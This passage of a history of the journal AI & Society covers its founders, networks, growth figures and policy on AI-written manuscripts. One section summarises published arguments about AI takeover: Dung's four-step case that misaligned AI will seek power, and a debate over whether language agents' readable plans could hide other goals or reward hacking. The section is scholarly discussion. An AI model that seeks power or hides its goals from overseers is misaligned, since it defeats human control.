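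Cooley had mostly told stories about particular workers, but the network gave the journal a general argument. Johannessen tried to show that no set of instructions could be complete, in a workshop or anywhere else.

### Law, medicine and the military

Other authors applied these arguments to particular professions. dblp's *AI & Society, Volume 2, 1988*, lists 29 articles and shorter pieces, and dblp's *AI & Society, Volume 3, 1989*, lists 27. "Expert systems" appears in three of the 1988 titles and seven of the 1989 titles. This counts only titles, but it suggests that the journal was publishing more about the programs that businesses and professions were buying.

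Ronald Stamper opened the 1988 volume with an article about expert systems in professional work. He cited a program that a group at Imperial College had written to represent the British Nationality Act as logical rules. Such a program treats the words in its rules as if they referred to fixed facts. Stamper argued that people in business and law use words to express values and exercise power, and that a community maintains the meaning of those words by using them. For example, the Act requires some applicants to be of "good character", and officials and courts decide what that means case by case. He also argued that a program's contents gradually stop being knowledge if the experts can no longer read and question its rules. He wanted formal notations that made a legal problem easier to understand, and computers that helped people solve problems together.

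Philip Leith, who had already criticised logic programs for law, wrote in the same issue. A year later the journal published Richard Susskind, who had helped build an expert system on the Latent Damage Act, a British law about faults discovered long after the work was done. Joseph Fulda wrote about expert systems as judges and the rights of the accused, the case Weizenbaum had emphasised, while Joseph Cannataci considered who is liable when an expert system is involved in a mistake. Liability is one practical answer to Narayanan's demand for accountability, because it gives the injured person someone to sue.

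Barrie Lipscombe asked how far computers should control medical decisions. In an earlier paper, "The Nurse as an Engineer" (second issue of 1987), Josefson was concerned that theories of nursing as an applied science overlook what experienced nurses learn at the bedside. Her work was close to Cooley's on machinists, but it dealt with a profession made up mostly of women, who are rarely mentioned in the accounts of lathes and drawing offices. Wendy Hall and Gillian Lovegrove wrote directly about women and AI in 1988, but their piece was only two pages long.

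The journal also published three substantial articles on the military. Chris Hables Gray assessed the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Program, which funded research on self-driving vehicles and software to assist pilots and commanders. Paul Edwards argued that American strategists after the Second World War had come to imagine the world as a closed system that computers could watch and control, an argument he later developed into a book, *The Closed World* (1996). Douglas D. Noble, who is not the historian David Noble on the journal's founding board, wrote about the influence of military research on education.

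Not everyone who wrote for the journal was worried. Jay Liebowitz wrote about AI creating new jobs from old ones, Karl Wiig gave a commercial view of knowledge-based systems, and the German AI researcher Wolfgang Bibel discussed opportunities as well as dangers. Peter Marcer argued that computers were "never likely to be smarter than people", which seems much less plausible now.

### Which founders wrote

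At least 18 of the 35 people Gill counted as founders wrote for the first three volumes. Besides the six authors in the first issue, they included Rosenbrock, who wrote on engineering as an art, and the sociologists Massimo Negrotti and Achille Ardigò. At the end of 1989, Gill published an article on participatory design, in which the future users of a system help to design it.

Weizenbaum, Winograd, Dennett, Minsky and Papert, the most famous of the American founders, wrote none of the six articles described above and nothing in the 1988 and 1989 volumes. Only two of the ten founders in the United States, Dreyfus and Bob Lawler, contributed in those two years, compared with five of the six from Germany and Scandinavia (Rauner, Brödner, Rasmussen, Göranzon and Johannessen). The American names may have helped to attract readers and reassure the publisher, but northern Europeans who studied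 work and skill did far more of the writing. This fits the decision to base the journal in Europe. It also meant that people like Bundy and Boden had to present Minsky's side of the argument about computation.

### Other AI journals of the 1980s

AI journals were multiplying when *AI & Society* appeared. The January 1987 issue of the *SIGART Newsletter*, a bulletin for American AI researchers, carried a publisher's announcement that the number of journals covering AI had grown from a few to at least ten in four years. Most of them were technical. The oldest, *Artificial Intelligence*, published research papers. *AI EDAM*, on AI in engineering design and manufacturing, also began in 1987, and its *Statement from the Editor* (1987) named its intended readers as engineers with difficult technical problems and AI researchers interested in applications. dblp's *AI Communications, Volume 1*, lists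 articles on the programming language Prolog and on Dutch word forms, along with a report on AI in East Germany.

Writing on social questions also appeared elsewhere, and some of it predated *AI & Society*. Bundy debated the nature of AI in 1983 in *AI Magazine*, which the American AI association sent to its members, and the magazine printed an essay by Nils Nilsson on AI, employment and income in 1984. That same year, Boden wrote about AI's social effects in *Futures* and the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology*, and Narayanan co-edited a book on its "human effects".

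Two of the newer journals shared authors as well as subjects with *AI & Society*. The announcement of *Applied Artificial Intelligence* promised "coverage of economic, social, and cultural impacts of AI". dblp's *Applied Artificial Intelligence, Volume 1* lists some such articles from 1987, including Negrotti on how AI researchers see human beings and Josefson on knowledge and experience. *Artificial Intelligence Review* had started in March 1986, more than a year before *AI & Society*. According to dblp's *Artificial Intelligence Review, Volume 1*, it published Ennals on training, Mark Halpern on the "ideology" of AI, and Masoud Yazdani and Blay Whitby on how AI might contribute to an accidental nuclear war.

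More specialised journals made similar promises. The April issue of the SIGART Newsletter (1987) announced *Computers and Translation*, which would cover the effects of computerised translation on translators and society, and *Advanced Robotics*, which would include social analysis and policy.

However, none of these journals gave most of its space to social questions. Yazdani and Whitby's article on nuclear war appeared in the same issue as technical papers on planning and computer vision. In *AI & Society*, by contrast, Edwards's article on Cold War strategy followed one by Fritz Böhle and Brigitte Milkau on what factory workers know from experience.

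## How the journal grew and changed, 1990 to 2026

In 1989 Gill's SEAKE Centre held a symposium where European and Japanese researchers discussed working together on human-centred systems, which began to widen the journal's largely European circle. During the 1990s the European Union supported several research networks in the field, and some of their members joined the journal's boards and wrote for it.

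### The Japanese and Indian networks

Cooley chaired the 1989 symposium. Yuji Masuda and Fumihiko Satofuka led the Japanese delegation, which Japan's foreign ministry sponsored. According to Gill, the meeting led to joint European and Japanese research on "anthropocentric" systems, the European Commission's term for human-centred systems. In the late 1990s Gill coordinated a network on cross-cultural innovation between European and Indian universities, and the Commission invited Cooley to chair its steering committee.

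Masuda and Satofuka joined the journal's boards, as did Ashok Jain and Partha Banerjee from the Indian network and Dietrich Brandt from Aachen, whom Cooley had introduced. The journal's subjects changed too, and its early articles contained a good reason for this. Johannessen had argued that people learn a skill by sharing in a practice. If so, machinists in Aachen and Delhi may know different things about the same machine, and a system designed around one group's skill may not suit the other. Gill says the Indian network gave the journal a framework for debating "knowledge, culture, and communication", a phrase that became its subtitle.

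Gill calls the journal a "catalyst" for these networks, but he edited the journal and coordinated one of them, so it is hard to tell what the journal itself contributed. After 2000, the editorial board also added the media artist Victoria Vesna, the AI researcher Toyoaki Nishida, Larry Stapleton, and Sha Xin Wei, who works on performance and philosophy.

### The book series and the birthday issue

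Gill also edited a Springer book series called Human-Centred Systems, which he credits with bringing in authors and readers from the arts, theatre and language. The journal's *Editorial* (1992) cites three Springer books that show the range of interests in its circle: one edited by Rosenbrock on designing human-centred technology, one by Negrotti on understanding "the artificial", and one by Göranzon and Florin on dialogue and technology.

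In June 2007, twenty years after the first issue, the journal published a "birthday issue" of just over 300 pages. McCarty (2007) sent the contents to Humanist, an email list about computing in the humanities, in a message titled *new publication*, and urged subscribers to at least glance at the titles. A section called "Reflections from the past" reprinted three articles from the first issue, by Boden, Bundy and Narayanan, and Rosenbrock's early article on engineering as an art. The other three authors from the first issue, Cooley, Ennals and Göranzon, wrote new articles. Cooley called his "From judgment to calculation", after the subtitle of Weizenbaum's book.

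The new articles reflect what the networks had added, with contributions from Banerjee, Brandt and Satofuka. Satofuka wrote about *kyosei*, a Japanese word for living together that can also mean "symbiosis", the relationship Cooley wanted between people and machines. Lauge Rasmussen asked what researchers had "gained and lost" in moving from a human-centred approach to one centred on human context. None of the ten American founders appears in the contents.

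Cooley remained chairman until 2016. That August, Gill announced that Cooley was in frail health and that the board wanted to make him the journal's patron as he stepped down. Gill wrote that the journal had by then grown "far beyond the initial aspirations" of its founding board.

### What the subtitle was

Gill's two anniversary editorials differ on whether human-centred systems or machine intelligence came first, but UCLouvain's undated record includes both in the journal's subtitle. A Mexican library's record of *AI and Society* (Gill, 1995) has the same subtitle and is dated 1995. Both of Gill's accounts place the journal in its human-centred phase that year.

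The catalogue of Dresden's technical university gives the same double subtitle for *AI & society* from 1987 onwards. This is weaker evidence for the early years, because the entry also wrongly lists the subtitle as current. Gill gives only "Journal of human-centred systems" for the launch, so the founders may have started with Cooley's shorter version and added the rest later. A 1987 title page would settle this. Either way, the first issue contained articles on both subjects, so Gill's phases must have been changes of emphasis.

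The journal's present subtitle is "Knowledge, Culture and Communication". In 2015 Gill dated this change to the turn of the century, and Satinder Gill's *AI & society, knowledge, culture and communication* (2023) uses the phrase in its title. The new subtitle does not mention machines or the kind of technology the founders wanted, and it covers a lot that the old one did not. For example, dblp's *AI & Society, Volume 39* (2024) lists Gill on Weizenbaum's ELIZA first, followed by Vesna and others on art, AI and colonialism. The journal still covers work, and the 2025 volume has studies of AI in radiology departments and in the Greek postal service.

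### Growth in figures

Journal Metrics' *Journal decision profile* (2026), which uses the open database OpenAlex, has these figures for the journal's output over the last ten years:

| Year | Works published |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 59 |
| 2017 | 124 |
| 2018 | 94 |
| 2019 | 65 |
| 2020 | 182 |
| 2021 | 204 |
| 2022 | 282 |
| 2023 | 205 |
| 2024 | 333 |
| 2025 | 647 |

These totals include editorials, book reviews and corrections, which made up about a quarter of the works from 2021 to 2024. Output grew about elevenfold in nine years and nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. Many of the newest titles are about ChatGPT and other generative AI.

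The journal also publishes more often. It was still a quarterly in 2007, but Researchr dates the first three issues of 2024 to February, April and June, and there were eight issues in 2025. The February 2025 issue, listed in dblp's *AI & Society, Volume 40*, has more than 70 pieces, compared with 29 in all of 1988.

AI & Society had an impact factor of 3.0 for 2022, and a Springer page lists 2.9 for 2023, along with 1,550,634 downloads that year. The impact factor, the best-known measure of citations, is roughly the average number of citations in a given year to each article the journal published in the previous two years. The journal's CiteScore, a similar measure from the database Scopus that covers four years, rose from 9.8 for 2024 to 10.9 for 2025. The two measures use different periods and count different documents, so their values cannot be compared directly.

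The rank of *AI & Society* depends on which journals it is compared with. Scopus placed it third of 854 philosophy journals for 2024. According to a Chinese guide to journals, it is in the second quartile of AI journals in the Journal Citation Reports index. Although the journal has very little to do with neuroscience, Journal Metrics ranks it 147th of 1,171 journals in that field.

Citation counts are weak evidence of influence. An author may cite an article to reject it, or include it in a list without reading it closely. Almost any journal about the social effects of AI will have gained citations since ChatGPT appeared, whatever the quality of its articles. According to the Chinese guide, about 17% of the journal's citations come from its own articles. Its authors may just be arguing with each other, but these self-citations make the total less useful as a measure of wider attention. Above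 all, Cooley wanted the journal to change how people such as engineers and hospital staff design systems, and citation counts don't measure that.

Journal Metrics accompanies the growth with a general warning that fast-growing journals "can change in scope and editorial standards". The scope of AI & Society has widened. The 2025 volume includes papers on tax revenue in the G7 countries, emotions in tweets about earthquakes and route planning for a robot guide dog, whose titles show no clear connection to the founders' questions. There is less evidence about standards. Accepted papers took a median of 196 days from submission to acceptance, longer than at most comparable journals, which does not suggest hurried reviewing. But that figure comes from only 35 papers, all in the medical database PubMed.

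### The editors and AI-written manuscripts

Karamjit Gill is still the journal's editor-in-chief, according to AI & Society's *Guidelines for Special Issue Proposals*, and Satinder Gill is managing editor. Marcus Foth, a professor at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT), has become an associate editor, according to QUT's *Announcement*. Foth works with Sha Xin Wei on the Curmudgeon Corner, a section for short, opinionated letters. The editorial board reviews these letters, while full-length articles go to outside referees.

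The journal now has to deal with AI in its own submissions. Its December 2025 issue carried a six-page editorial on the subject, *The machine in the manuscript: editorial dilemmas* (Shin, Suchanová and colleagues, 2025). At least three of the six authors, Jeffrey White, Liam Magee and Manh-Tung Ho, had also published in earlier issues that year.

According to the statement of aims that Paperity reproduces for *AI & Society*, using large language models for anything except grammar and translation is "strongly discouraged". The exception makes sense because many of the journal's readers, by its own account, use English as a second or foreign language. The statement does not forbid other uses, however, or specify what happens to an author who ignores the rule. Not all of the journal's authors would support even this rule. In March 2025 Shuo Wang and Hiromi Yokoyama published a short piece whose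 title asks why academics should not be "more tolerant of ChatGPT in academic writing".

Other editors have the same problem. In *An Explosion of Submissions*, Meijer and Webster (2026) report that manuscripts sent to their journal, *Information Polity*, have more than doubled since 2023. They first thought the journal was becoming more attractive, but now worry about the strain on editors and reviewers. *AI & Society* published about three times as many works in 2025 as in 2023. Without figures for submissions and rejections, outsiders cannot tell how much of that growth came from interest in the subject and how much from AI making papers easier to write.

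### How the journal treats AI risk

Gill discussed existential risk from AI in both anniversary editorials. In 2015 he mentioned growing concern about a "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences", drawing on a panel that the American AI association held in 2008 and 2009. He answered that people make choices at each stage of a technology's development, and that these choices depend on whether they want "machines with purpose or machines for calculation". In 2016 he linked concern about superintelligence to Cooley's complaint that people now trust science much as medieval society trusted religion. Cooley feared that "we confer life on machines and diminish ourselves", and so become observers of life.

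On this view, people lose control by handing over their judgement a little at a time, even if the machine has no aims of its own. Gill (2020), in *Prediction paradigm*, applied the same idea to existing products, such as facial recognition systems meant to predict how citizens will behave. The remedy is to leave decisions with people. But this barely addresses cases where developers have a good purpose and the system turns out to pursue a different one.

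Leonard Dung started from that problem in the March 2025 issue and argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The argument has four main steps:

1. It will be possible by then to build AI that is capable of disempowering humanity.
2. If it is possible, someone will build it, because developers have strong incentives and find it hard to coordinate.
3. Giving AI the goals its designers intend is difficult, and many groups may build powerful systems, so some of these systems will have the wrong goals.
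4. Taking power from people would help with a wide range of wrong goals, so such a system will try to do it.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini were more optimistic in the February issue, mainly because of the third step. They considered language agents, which are programs that repeatedly call a language model to make plans and carry them out. People can give such an agent its goal in ordinary words, so developers don't have to express the goal as a numerical reward, which a system may learn to collect without doing what they meant. The agent also stores its goals and plans as readable text, so developers can check the plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concluded that language agents make an existential catastrophe less likely.

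The disagreement depends largely on whether the stored text controls what the agent does. If the underlying model has learned other goals in training, or works things out without writing them down, its plans could look harmless and people would miss the danger. In the April issue, Preston Estep objected to takeover predictions in general, arguing that they wrongly attribute human traits to AI. Dung could reply that the fourth step doesn't assume human traits, only that power is useful for many purposes.

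Morgan Luck asked whether it would be bad for a friendly superintelligent AI to have power over us. Robert Sparrow had argued in the journal that it would, on the grounds that people are unfree whenever someone can interfere with their choices at will, even if they never do, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. Luck accepted that people might lose some freedom but thought the right kind of AI might be permissible. According to *A tribute to Richard Ennals*, such an AI would give people as much freedom as possible while keeping the ability to interfere for the right reasons.

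Luck compared this with an alien civilisation that could interfere with us but is too benevolent to do so without good reason. Wishing that no such civilisation existed seemed to him "a particularly egregious instance of anthropocentricity". The comparison is less persuasive than it looks, because people would choose to create the AI, unlike the aliens, and would have to trust their own judgement that it was friendly. In the next issue, Polychronis Koutsakis and Despoina Giannakaki published "There is no 'AI' in 'Freedom' or in 'God'", which appears to be a reply. The journal's founders would probably have sided with Sparrow, since their networks used "anthropocentric" as a term of praise in the 1990s.

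Some authors think AI safety gets too much attention. In a three-page comment in February 2025, Deepak P called it "necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic". Deepak P worried, among other things, that labelling an exploitative system safe can make it look acceptable. The Lucas stewards would have made a similar objection, since a machine tool can be perfectly safe and still take away a worker's skill.

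### Later journals and conferences

*AI & Society* now has several competitors, and their subjects overlap a good deal.

*Minds and Machines*, which began in 1991, is mainly about the philosophy of AI and the mind, including whether a computer can understand anything. But any of the first three articles listed on dblp for Volume 36 (2026) could have appeared in *AI & Society*. They are about human-centred design under the EU's AI Act, generative AI and the decline of human expression, and judges who work with AI.

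*Big Data & Society*, founded in 2014, has a stronger base in the social sciences. Its authors study how companies and governments collect data and use it to sort people, often without asking whether the software counts as AI. Journal Metrics lists the journal among those most comparable to *AI & Society*.

*AI and Ethics* is the journal closest in subject to *AI & Society*. Springer also publishes it, and its first volume appeared in 2021. The journal focuses on ethics, regulation and policy, including bias in face recognition and the use of AI in weapons. It had 2.1 million downloads in 2025, more than *AI & Society* had in 2023.

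The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which two American computing associations started in 2018, brings computer scientists together with philosophers, lawyers and social scientists. Its papers often deal more directly with the technology. In one, for example, researchers audited the audio recordings that developers use to train AI and found bias against women and a lot of copyrighted work.

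*AI & Society* differs from all four in how much space it gives artists and short polemics, and in its origins in a movement about factory work. It has also published criticism of that tradition, including Mark Ryan's "We're only human after all: a critique of human-centred AI" in March 2025.
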